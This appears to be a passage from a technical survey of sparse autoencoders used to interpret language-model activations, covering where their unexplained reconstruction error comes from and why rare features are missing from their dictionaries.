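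The constant cannot be a hard limit, because an infinitely wide SAE with one latent for each activation would have no error. But getting close to zero error is impractical if the remaining error is noise in many dimensions. If each activation is reconstructed from a single latent and the noise has 100 dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest reconstruction would take about 2¹⁰⁰ (roughly 10³⁰) times as many latents.

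## What the unexplained variance consists of

The constant term in the scaling law suggests that some of the unexplained variance is hard to remove, but a curve fitted to the total error cannot show what the error contains. Engels and colleagues therefore examined the error vectors themselves.

### Predicting the error from the activation

The researchers studied 329 SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope for Google's Gemma 2 models and Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and discarded the first 200 or so tokens of each, because those are easier to reconstruct. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and tested it on the other 97,000, so overfitting could not inflate the scores.

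A linear probe, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of the activation's entries, explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the squared length of the reconstruction error. It did worst in the first few layers and the last few. Outside the early layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity or the activation's length did much worse. Small and wide SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly.

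It is harder to predict the whole error vector than its length. For this, Engels and colleagues looked for the matrix $b$ that best turns the activation into the error:

$$b^* = \arg\min_{b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b\,x - (x - \hat{x}) \rVert_2^2$$

The best matrix explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Its prediction, $b^*x$, is the linear error. The rest, $x - \hat{x} - b^*x$, is the nonlinear error. If $R^2$ is the share of the error that the matrix explains, the nonlinear error as a share of the activations' variance is roughly

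$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} \approx \text{FVU} \times (1 - R^2)$$

Suppose an SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained and the matrix predicts half of that error. The nonlinear error is then 15% of the variance. If a wider SAE leaves 20% unexplained but the matrix predicts only a quarter of the error, the nonlinear error is still 15%.

The roughly constant nonlinear error in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B fits this pattern, and Engels and colleagues also found a roughly constant nonlinear error in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At a fixed L0, widening the SAE reduced only the linear error, even on individual tokens. In four other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, but there were too few SAEs for those layers to be sure of the trend. Raising L0, which allows more active latents per token, reduced the nonlinear error.

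The matrix did more than correct the length of the reconstructions. SAEs tend to make their reconstructions too short, and those of Gemma Scope are about 10% shorter than the activations. If the matrix had only corrected for this, its prediction would have pointed in nearly the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

### A model of where the error comes from

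To explain these results, Engels and colleagues suppose that an activation is a sum of $n$ sparse features plus a dense component, which is anything that does not fit into a few directions, such as random noise. They also suppose that an SAE with $m$ latents learns the $m$ most common features, but imperfectly. The error then has three parts:

$$x - \hat{x} \;=\; \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} \;+\; \text{Dense}(x) \;+\; \text{Introduced}(x)$$

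Here $y_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $w_i$ is its strength. The last term is the distortion the SAE introduces when it gets the direction or strength of a learned feature slightly wrong.

The assumption about common features has some independent support. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, proved that, under certain conditions, sparse dictionaries of increasing size recover more and more of the most common features. They also trained SAEs of many sizes on two text-embedding models and found that about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs.

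Unlearned features and the dense component should be linearly predictable if they occupy directions at right angles to the learned features, because a matrix can then keep those directions and discard the others. Distortion should not be linearly predictable, because an SAE is nonlinear and a small change in the activation can switch a latent on or off. Wider SAEs have fewer unlearned features, which would explain why the linear error shrinks with width while the nonlinear error stays the same.

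A few invented examples show how well this correspondence works.

| What the SAE does | Share of the error that a linear regression explains |
|---|---|
| Has no latent for a feature with a direction of its own | 100% |
| Sets a feature's strength to zero whenever it is below 2, when the strengths 0, 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely | 7% |
| Returns 90% of every feature's strength | 100% |
| Has a latent for only one of two equally rare features that point in opposite directions | about 50% |

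The first two rows fit the model. In the third, all the error is linear even though no feature is missing. In the last, a feature is missing but half the error is nonlinear, because no linear map can separate two features that share a dimension. If the superposition hypothesis is right, many real features overlap, so missing features could contribute to the nonlinear error too. Engels and colleagues allow for this by treating the nonlinear error as an upper bound on the distortion.

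They also tested the method on data with known answers. In place of activations, they used an SAE's reconstructions, which are sums of known directions, and passed them through the SAE again. They masked some latents to imitate unlearned features, added noise to the input to imitate the dense component, and added noise to the output to imitate distortion. Their estimate of the dense component correlated at 0.98 with the input noise, and their estimate of the distortion correlated at 0.90 with the output noise. But the method failed, even without noise, when they built the activations from 100,000 random directions in a 4,000-dimensional space. It therefore works only if the model's true features are arranged like an SAE's latents, which nobody can check directly.

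These experiments show that a linear map can predict a large part of the error, and that this part shrinks as SAEs get wider. The claim that the linearly predictable part consists largely of missing features is an inference. The regression produces a matrix, which doesn't identify individual missing features or their number.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* adds evidence for the inference. It repeats the analysis on Gemma 2 9B with SAEs trained only on clinical text, which can use their whole dictionary for the features of one domain. Their errors were smaller than those of Gemma Scope SAEs and less linearly predictable. This would be expected if the linear error of general-purpose SAEs includes many specialised features that did not fit in their dictionaries.

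### Testing whether the two parts differ

Engels and colleagues ran three tests to see whether the linear and nonlinear errors are different in character.

One test measured how well a linear probe of the activation could predict the squared length of each part. The prediction should work well for a sum of sparse features at right angles. Suppose one feature always has strength 2 when active and another always has strength 3. The squared length is 4 if only the first is active, 9 if only the second is, and 13 if both are. A probe can match these values exactly by multiplying the first strength by 2 and the second by 3, then adding the results. With overlapping features or varying strengths, the prediction is only approximate. The probe predicted the squared length of the full activation almost perfectly, but it did notably worse for the nonlinear error than for the linear error. This suggests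 that the nonlinear error contains a smaller proportion of unlearned features.

In another test, they trained new SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from one SAE with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The two parts were about equal in size. After about 100 million tokens, the FVU was about 0.54 for the SAE trained on the linear error and about 0.59 for the one trained on the nonlinear error.

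They then compared how interpretable the new latents were. For each of 1,000 latents from each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation based on passages that activated the latent, then used only that explanation to predict whether the latent would be active on other passages. Its predictions scored about five percentage points higher for latents from the SAE trained on the linear error.

These differences are modest, and each new SAE explained less than half of its target. They may also be partly due to how the linear error is defined. It is a matrix multiplied by the activation, so if the activation is a sparse sum of features, the linear error is a sparse sum of the same features with altered directions. That should be easier for an SAE to learn whether or not the original dictionary lacked those features.

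In the remaining test, Engels and colleagues replaced activations with SAE reconstructions, added back either the linear or the nonlinear error, and measured how much of the model's lost predictive performance this recovered. Each part recovered about as much as its size would suggest, though the linear error perhaps recovered slightly more. Researchers therefore cannot dismiss the nonlinear error as noise that has no effect on later layers.

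### Attempts to reduce the nonlinear error

An SAE can fail because its dictionary has the wrong directions or because its encoder chooses the wrong entries for an activation. The encoder is a single matrix multiplication followed by a threshold, so it may well miss the best combination. Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind proposed a way to separate the two problems in a set of 2024 research notes that also includes work by Conmy and Nanda. His method keeps the dictionary but replaces the encoder with a search for a good combination for each activation. The search algorithm, gradient pursuit, repeatedly picks the entry that best matches the unexplained part of the activation and adjusts the strengths, until it has used the permitted number of entries.

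Engels and colleagues applied this to Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, keeping the number of active latents the same. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear error barely changed. They call the small part that disappeared "encoder error" and suggest that the search mainly fixed simple linear errors, such as reconstructions that were too small.

This result fits poorly with their model, because a better choice of latents and strengths should reduce the nonlinear error if it is mostly distortion introduced by the SAE. The distortion may come from slightly wrong directions in the dictionary, which gradient pursuit cannot change. Alternatively, much of the nonlinear error may be something else, such as missing features that overlap with learned ones.

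Engels and colleagues had more success predicting the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of the components that add up to the residual stream there (the previous layer's stream and the outputs of attention and the MLP). Each reconstruction explained 6% to 10% of the total error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer-20 SAE's own reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but this figure is misleading because they calculate the nonlinear error by subtracting that reconstruction. A researcher tracing a computation could use such predictions to attribute part of an error node to identifiable sources, though most of the error would remain unattributed.

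### Features that form curves and surfaces

Some properties take a range of values, and models may represent them as curves or surfaces instead of separate directions. The days of the week, for example, form a loop. Researchers call such shapes feature manifolds.

An SAE can reconstruct some manifolds without error. A circle lies in a plane, so four latents, pointing up, down, left and right, can reconstruct every point on it. But if training penalises the sum of the latents' strengths, the SAE may still lower its loss by using more of them. With four latents, a point on a circle of radius 1 halfway between "up" and "right" needs a strength of about 0.71 from each, or 1.41 in total. A fifth latent pointing straight at it needs a strength of only 1. With eight evenly spaced latents, the total is never more than about 1.08. The SAE can therefore keep adding latents around the circle, a behaviour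 called tiling, even when its reconstruction is already good.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out what this could do to rare features. In their model, the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and an SAE that gives $n$ latents to a manifold has a loss on it proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. When $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

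$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for instance, a dictionary ten times as wide finds only about six times as many features. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were ordinary directions, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to that one manifold.

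If real SAEs used many latents to tile a single multidimensional feature, the unexplained variance would contain many missing features that a wider dictionary was slow to pick up. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether this happens. In their experiments, SAEs trained on hollow spheres of higher dimension could use at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off. When the feature varied in strength as well as position, which they consider more realistic, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two latents per dimension. Heavy tiling of a simple curve should leave many latents with almost identical directions. They found few such latents in Gemma Scope SAEs, and in the SAE they inspected most closely, the nearest neighbours of these latents never became active.

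Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five designs of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, including colours, temperatures, years and days of the week, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that the manifold occupies. The SAEs had spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents, which the researchers call dilution. Most SAEs represented years with some latents that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade.

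Engels and colleagues listed nonlinear features as a possible part of the dense component. But the reconstruction largely preserved the shape of the manifolds in this study. Manifolds therefore seem to better explain why single latents are hard to interpret than why variance is missing. Shi and colleagues also point out that curvature alone does not imply an error that never goes away.

### Signals that are always on

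In the sparse picture, most features are absent from most tokens, but some information, such as a token's position in its sentence, could be relevant to every token. Some SAE latents are active on more than 10% of tokens, and researchers have disagreed about whether these "dense latents" are artefacts of training.

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the language model or from the SAE's training procedure. They removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the layer 25 activations of Gemma 2 2B, and a new SAE trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. When they removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense latents, the new SAE still learned dense ones. The dense signal therefore comes from the language model.

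Many dense latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, apparently because a latent cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two to represent both directions along a single line. Some pairs tracked the position in a sentence or paragraph. Others were related to the model's uncertainty about the next token, or promoted next tokens that start with a particular letter. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

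This supports the idea, which Engels and colleagues took from Gao and colleagues, that activations have a dense component. But Engels and colleagues assumed that an SAE could not learn this component because it does not fit into a few directions. Dense latents are already in the dictionary, so they contribute to the explained variance. The unexplained variance would have to come from a different dense signal, spread over too many directions for an SAE to capture.

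In many models, one dense direction is far larger than all the others. A few tokens have extremely large values, called massive activations, in a few entries of the activation. These values give attention heads a default place to attend. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along a single direction. An SAE can score very well by reconstructing that direction alone. The paper's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

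That distortion hardly affects the results of Engels and colleagues, who used the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections. Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the main direction was typically only 2–5% higher than the total FVU for those collections, but about twice the total FVU for the newer Gemma Scope 2.

The main direction also uses up latents. In SAEs for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations pointed partly along it. Delisle and Tan therefore removed this direction before training and added it back exactly afterwards. Engels and colleagues had suggested a similar remedy, a separate channel for dense signals. Removing the direction reduced the error outside it by 33.9% for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% for the other models. Before this change, SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the direction unexplained, so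 most of that remainder must have some other source.

### Better sparse coding

Part of the reconstruction error that earlier SAEs left depends on their design. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that an encoder with one matrix and a threshold is too simple to find good combinations of dictionary entries. They also let latents take negative values, so that one latent can replace an opposite pair. The resulting SAEs had lower reconstruction error than standard TopK SAEs.

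In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured the encoder's contribution to unexplained variance on artificial activations with known features. They trained ordinary SAEs, froze the dictionaries, and searched for the best combination of latents for each activation, much as Engels and colleagues had done. With about 3,000 features, a TopK SAE learned the dictionary almost perfectly, and the search reduced the unexplained variance from 19% to 8%. With about 12,000 features, the SAE learned a poor dictionary, and the search reduced it only from 60% to 58%.

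The second reduction is about 4% of the unexplained variance, similar to the 3–5% that Engels and colleagues found on Gemma 2 9B. A poor dictionary could therefore produce the same small improvement they found, so their result is weak evidence that SAE encoders work well. The comparison is only suggestive, because Choi and colleagues used random directions, which Engels and colleagues had found to be a poor substitute for real features.

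Choi and colleagues then used the search throughout training, so that the dictionary learned from better combinations. This recovered the true features almost perfectly in all 16 of their artificial settings, including some where ordinary SAEs failed. If it works as well on language models, some of the nonlinear error may result from how SAEs learn their dictionaries rather than from a permanent property of activations. Researchers could test this by repeating the linear regressions on dictionaries trained in the new way.

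A lower error would not by itself mean that the new latents were closer to the model's features. In Smith's experiments, gradient pursuit and the ordinary encoder largely agreed about when a latent was strongly active, but their weak activations were barely correlated, and he could not tell whether the weak ones were real features or noise. Anthropic's researchers had chosen simple encoders partly because they worried that a dictionary that depends on a long search might contain features the model never uses, since the model probably cannot run such a search to recover its own features.

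## Features too rare for the dictionary to find

Better training may reduce reconstruction error without adding rare features to the dictionary, because learning them barely lowers an SAE's training loss. In July 2024, Chris Olah argued that these rare features could be the vast majority of what a language model represents.

### Olah's argument

Olah's note, in a research update from Anthropic, concerns the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. It has a width of 34 million, but about 65% of the latents were "dead", meaning that they never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens. That left about 12 million live ones (Olah's figure is 13 million). His argument has four steps:

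1. The dictionary has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods.
2. Claude also knows about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about street crossings.
3. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks.
4. The model therefore probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, and the missing ones are correspondingly rarer.

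He makes the same argument about people. Claude can identify Chris Olah, but the dictionary was far from having a latent for him. He also suggests that models may have features for reciting particular memorised texts, and that these features could be numerous and extremely rare. He adds that each rare feature matters less because it seldom comes up.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, but the fourth assumes that features in general follow the same pattern as those for places in San Francisco. Many latents represent things like grammar or programming syntax, which may not divide into ever smaller items as a city does. If only 1% of the 12 million live latents were like the ones for neighbourhoods, a hundred missing features for each would add 12 million, which would double the total rather than multiply it by a hundred.

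The fourth step also assumes that a model has a feature for each thing it knows.

### Knowing something without a feature for it

A model could represent a place by combining broader features. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City. Street crossings suit this explanation especially well, because a model with features for 1,000 streets could represent any of the 499,500 possible pairs without a feature for any particular crossing.

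The knowledge could also be in the model's weights, the numbers set during training. An activation contains only what the model has computed for the current text. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from a single layer, halfway through the model. Later layers might produce a coffee shop's address directly from the words in its name. In that case, a dictionary of any width would find no feature for the shop in the middle layer.

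Some evidence supports Olah's view too. The 4-million and 34-million dictionaries have a group of latents about earthquakes, with no apparent counterpart in the 1-million one. All three describe the same model, so the smallest dictionary missed something that was present in the activations. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it. But this example doesn't show how far the pattern continues as dictionaries grow, and the model itself presumably has no separate features for sufficiently rare concepts.

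Researchers could test for composition by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstructions and asking the model about the coffee shop. If the model still answered correctly, the reconstructions would contain enough information to identify the shop, even though no single latent stood for it.

### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues looked for missing features more systematically by taking lists of related concepts and checking how many had a latent. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt containing it, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each latent from the texts that activated it, and a person judged whether any explanation named the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responded to. An explanation that mentioned "mid-20th century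 physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not qualify, but "especially Richard Feynman" would barely qualify.

Claude could name all 32 London boroughs and tens of streets in many of them, but the dictionary of 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs, or roughly 19.

The 60% could be too low, because the method would miss a borough whose latent ranked sixth or had a vague explanation. The model might also identify a borough by combining "London" with a few features for location and character. However, a latent can pass this test even if it responds to only a few mentions of its borough.

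Still, the test has one advantage over the coffee-shop argument. The number of boroughs is known, so the result is a share of a complete list.

### How wide would a dictionary have to be?

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues used four longer lists: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each had 100 to 200 concepts that a single word could express without much ambiguity. They estimated how common each concept was by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data. (This overcounts some, such as the element lead.)

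Common concepts almost always had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The dividing line was similar for all four lists and moved towards rarer concepts as the dictionaries grew. For a concept with frequency $p$ and a dictionary with $N$ live latents, the results roughly follow

$$P(\text{the concept has a latent}) \approx g(\log(pN))$$

where $g$ is an S-shaped curve. It passes 50% when $pN$ is slightly below 1, so a concept has an even chance of a latent when its frequency is a little under $1/N$.

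| Width of the dictionary | Live latents | Approximate frequency for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

For a city whose name appears once in 5 million tokens, $pN$ is about 0.2, 0.5 and 2.4 in the three dictionaries. The smallest dictionary probably has no latent for the city, the middle one may or may not have one, and the largest probably does.

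Templeton and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the $n$-th most common item in a population has a frequency roughly proportional to $1/n$. If an SAE learns features in order of frequency, the rarest feature in a dictionary with $N$ live latents is about the $N$-th most common overall, so its frequency is roughly proportional to $1/N$.

By the same relation, a dictionary needs about a billion live latents to represent a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If 65% of its latents were dead, as in the largest dictionary, it would need nearly 3 billion in total. Olah's hundredfold increase would require about 1.2 billion live latents.

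The computation needed would rise even faster than the width. Templeton and colleagues note that it is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. They also reason that, if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature, training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. On these assumptions, learning a hundred times as many features would take 10,000 times as much computation. They expect that finding every feature in every layer with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model did. They have no estimate of the total number of features, but think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short.

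The curve doesn't show why rare concepts lack latents. The SAEs' training text closely resembled Claude's, so a word that was rare in one was rare in the other. There may have been too few examples for the SAE to learn the feature, or too few for the model to form one. Training a new SAE on different text without changing the model can help separate these explanations, and several teams have since trained SAEs this way.

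### Latents that miss most of their concept

Having a latent for a borough is not the same as detecting the borough reliably. In the same Anthropic update, Turner, Jermyn and Batson distinguish two properties of a latent:

- **Specificity** is the probability that the concept is present when the latent is active.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability that the latent is active when the concept is present.

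Specificity in this sense is what many other fields call precision, and sensitivity is recall. Suppose a borough comes up in 1,000 passages, and a latent is active in 100 of them and nowhere else. The latent's specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is only 10%. Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading passages that activate it. Here all of those passages would mention the borough, so researchers couldn't learn from them that the latent misses the other 900.

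Turner and his colleagues tested sensitivity on latents that *Scaling Monosemanticity* had presented as clear examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet read 160,000 passages of 128 tokens and rated how relevant each concept was, from 0 to 10. The researchers kept the passages rated 9 or higher and checked whether the latent activated anywhere in them. The Golden Gate Bridge was too rare in the sample to test. The latents for brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions did not activate on most of the relevant passages. For example, the brain-science latent did not activate on a discussion of why nerve fibres do not grow through scar tissue, which Claude had rated 10.

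Other latents covered some of the gaps. One was active very close to the word "brain", often where the brain-science latent was not. For tourist attractions, a latent that responded to their history was active in every passage rated 9 or above. A dictionary can therefore cover a concept better than any single latent does. But even groups of latents did not account for every clear instance, and the researchers say missing features may be part of the reason.

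In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found much higher sensitivity with a different test. They collected 15 short texts that activated a latent, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated it. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for Gemma Scope SAEs with 65,000 latents, and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in one of the million-latent SAEs, 82 activated on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth.

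The new texts did not cause the failures. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate their latent as indistinguishable from the original examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it.

Tian and colleagues tested the latent on new texts they wrote to resemble its own examples, while the Anthropic researchers looked for passages that fitted a human description of the concept. A latent that responds only to neuroscience textbooks could do very well on the first test and badly on the second. The second test is more relevant to someone who wants to use the latent to detect brain science.

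Neither test provides much evidence about rare features. Tian and colleagues needed 15 activating examples of each latent from 2 million tokens, so they excluded any latent active less often than about once in 130,000 tokens. They also excluded latents that often failed to activate on shortened versions of those examples. Together, the two rules removed 79% of the latents in the million-latent SAEs. The decline with width remained after they allowed for how often latents were active. One known cause is that a latent for a broad topic, such as mathematics, may not activate when a latent for a more specific topic, such as algebra, is active.

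Sensitivity also limits what we can conclude from the borough test. If each borough latent responded to only half the mentions of its borough, the dictionary would cover only half of all borough mentions, even if every borough had a latent.

### Why the species estimators do not carry over

Ecologists' formulas for estimating the number of unseen species would be convenient for estimating the number of missing features, because they don't require a list of concepts. One might treat latents as species, count how many are active exactly once and how many exactly twice in a sample of text, and apply the Chao1 formula.

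That would estimate how many latents happened to be inactive in the sample. But those latents are already in the dictionary, and the estimate would not cover features outside it. The formula might help estimate how many of the 22 million "dead" latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE are merely rare. A latent active on one token in 10 million has a 37% chance of being inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens. The formula would still need adjusting, because a text about one subject activates the same latents repeatedly, so its tokens are not independent draws.

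Chao1 also starts from the number of kinds observed, which for an SAE depends on the chosen width. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on artificial data with 16,384 features, and assumes that each SAE learns roughly the first 4,096 features. Doubling the width would have raised the number observed without changing the data.

Finally, training an SAE differs from drawing individuals at random. A botanist adds a species to the list after finding one plant, but a feature can appear thousands of times in training and still get no latent. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google trained its Gemma Scope SAEs with 524,000 latents on 8 billion tokens. If the relation found in Claude 3 Sonnet also held there, and every latent was live, a concept would need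 to appear about once in 524,000 tokens, or about 15,000 times during training, to have an even chance of getting a latent. A concept that appeared 1,000 times would probably be missing because more common features had taken the available latents, and there would be no singleton or doubleton from which to infer that it existed.

Comparing the dictionary with an independent list of concepts is a sounder method, because the list doesn't depend on what the SAE learned. But a list contains only concepts that someone thought to include, and people tend to think of fairly common things that have names. If SAEs also find those features most easily, the comparison will overestimate the dictionary's coverage. It can also underestimate coverage, because the model may have no separate feature for a concept on the list.

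Matching latents to concepts also gets less reliable when the concepts are rare. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares SAEs for image models with human labels, including detailed descriptions of birds. For the rare label "purple underparts", none of the four images retrieved through the matching latents showed such a bird. Large dictionaries can also produce matches by chance because they have more latents, so the study subtracts the score of an untrained SAE.

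### Looking for rare features on purpose

Neuroscientists look for rare cells by enriching a sample for them before sequencing it, and interpretability researchers can do something similar with text. A physics term that is very rare on the web may be common in physics papers, so an SAE trained on those papers is more likely to learn a feature for it.

In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) start with a small seed of relevant text, search a large general collection for similar passages, and continue training an existing SAE on them. For physics, they used a seed of 9,200 tokens to find 13.9 million more. Searching by meaning worked better than searching by keyword, especially when they tested the SAE on a different style of physics text.

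The test of how well the SAE covered rare concepts used the ten tokens that each latent most strongly promotes as the model's next word. A token in a physics paper counted as covered if it appeared on at least one latent's list. The specialised SAE covered a much larger share of the rare tokens than an SAE with further training on general text, and many of the rare tokens it covered were physics terms. This is only a proxy for recall, because a latent that promotes a word does not necessarily become active whenever the concept appears.

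They also changed what training tries to minimise. An ordinary SAE minimises the average loss, which rare features hardly affect. Muhamed and colleagues used a "tilted" loss instead:

$$\tilde{L}(t) = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{t L_i}\right)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $N$ is the number of examples, and a larger $t$ gives more weight to examples with higher losses. Suppose 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one rare example has a loss of 5. Reducing the rare loss to 3 lowers the average only from 1.04 to 1.02, but with $t = 2$ it lowers the tilted loss from 2.71 to 1.21. The tilted SAEs covered more of the rare tokens, but their latents tended to be broader. Muhamed and colleagues describe this as higher recall with less precise control.

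The practical benefit is less clear. One experiment tested it on gender, which is not a rare concept, using the same kind of professor-and-nurse classifier as SAEBench. They deleted latents related to gender and measured accuracy separately for the men and women in each profession. Accuracy for the lowest-scoring group was 76.0% with a general SAE and 88.5% with a specialised one. When they retrained the classifier after the deletion, the figures were 89.0% and 89.5%, so nearly all the advantage disappeared.

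In a variation on this experiment, Muhamed and colleagues kept only the first eighth of the latents in the general SAE's dictionary, and accuracy for the worst group fell from 76.0% to 48.6%. Giving the smaller dictionary specialised training raised it to 78.8%. A small dictionary can therefore do about as well on a narrow subject as one eight times its size, if its latents are devoted to that subject.

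The clinical SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* have latents for infectious mononucleosis, taste sensations and the hair cells of the ear. The paper's medical examples from a general Gemma Scope SAE include latents for the word "often" and for the articles "a" and "an". These examples suggest that the model represents medical concepts that general SAEs overlook, but they are selected and do not establish that the general SAE had no latent for mononucleosis.

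There is also a way to add a specialised dictionary without replacing the general one. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) keep a trained SAE fixed and train a small second one to predict its reconstruction errors on text from one domain. They then add the two outputs together. The second SAE had only 1,024 latents, of which about five were active at a time. For Qwen 2.5 7B, explained variance rose in all three domains they tried:

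| Type of text | General SAE alone | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| United Nations debates | 69.3% | 77.4% |

On general text, explained variance hardly changed from its original 71.9%. Retraining the whole SAE on the UN debates worked better for the debates, explaining 85.0% of the variance, but reduced explained variance on general text to 51.5%. Adding 1,024 new latents to the old dictionary worked almost as well as a second SAE, so the extra latents seem to matter more than how they are trained. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extends the idea to a chain of SAEs, each trained on what the previous ones left unexplained.

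A thousand latents were enough to explain much more of the language model's activity on chemistry and Russian, even though the model had not changed. So at least some of what the general SAE missed was already in the model, which helps answer the question the frequency curve left open.

It is still unclear how many rare features this recovers. Koriagin and colleagues measured explained variance and prediction loss rather than the share of concepts that have a latent, and explained variance can rise a good deal even if an SAE learns only the most common features of a domain. A more direct test would use Templeton and colleagues' method to check which chemical elements have a latent before and after training on chemistry.

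All these methods also require researchers to choose the domain first. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the quality of the seed text. Researchers can't choose seed text for a feature they don't suspect exists.

### Learning more from rare examples

Vafaii and colleagues try to make SAEs better at learning rare features in general, without choosing a domain. They show that ordinary training is slow because a feature affects its latent's direction only when it is active. For an isolated feature active on a share $\rho$ of tokens, the average correction is proportional to $\rho$. In the simplest case, the error in the direction after training time $t$ is

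$$\text{error}(t) = \text{error}(0)\, e^{-\eta \rho t}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. A feature active on one token in 100,000 therefore takes 1,000 times as long to learn as one active on one token in 100. Adam, the training algorithm that many SAEs use, reduces the gap but does not close it.

BeFOND uses "natural gradients", which divide each correction by roughly how often the latent is active. Under idealised conditions, $\rho$ drops out of the exponent, so the dictionary learns rare and common features equally fast. BeFOND also replaces the encoder with repeated adjustments, in which latents with overlapping directions compete to explain the activation.

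Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a source of artificial activations whose feature frequencies follow a power law by default. With 16,384 latents for 16,384 features, it detected the rarest quarter of the features better than all the SAEs they compared it with, as measured by F1, which combines precision and recall.

On Gemma 2 2B, single latents from BeFOND, trained on 50 million tokens, had an average classification accuracy of 78.9% across 113 tasks. Single latents from a Gemma Scope SAE of the same width, trained on 8 billion tokens, averaged 77.4%. BeFOND used far less data, but the tasks use concepts that people have already labelled, so the result is weak evidence about rare ones.

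BeFOND also needs more computation per token, and it can't learn features that are absent from its training data. A feature that appears once in a billion tokens has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a sample of 50 million.

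## Whether there is a definite list to complete

Calling a list 73% complete means dividing by a total. This seems reasonable for the forest in Colombia, because botanists mostly agree on which plants belong to the same species. It is less clear that a brain has a definite number of cell types, or a language model a definite number of features. Two researchers who study the same tissue or model could draw up different lists. If an item is on only one list, the other researcher may have overlooked it, or may have sorted the same cells or features into different categories.

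### Where one cell type ends and the next begins

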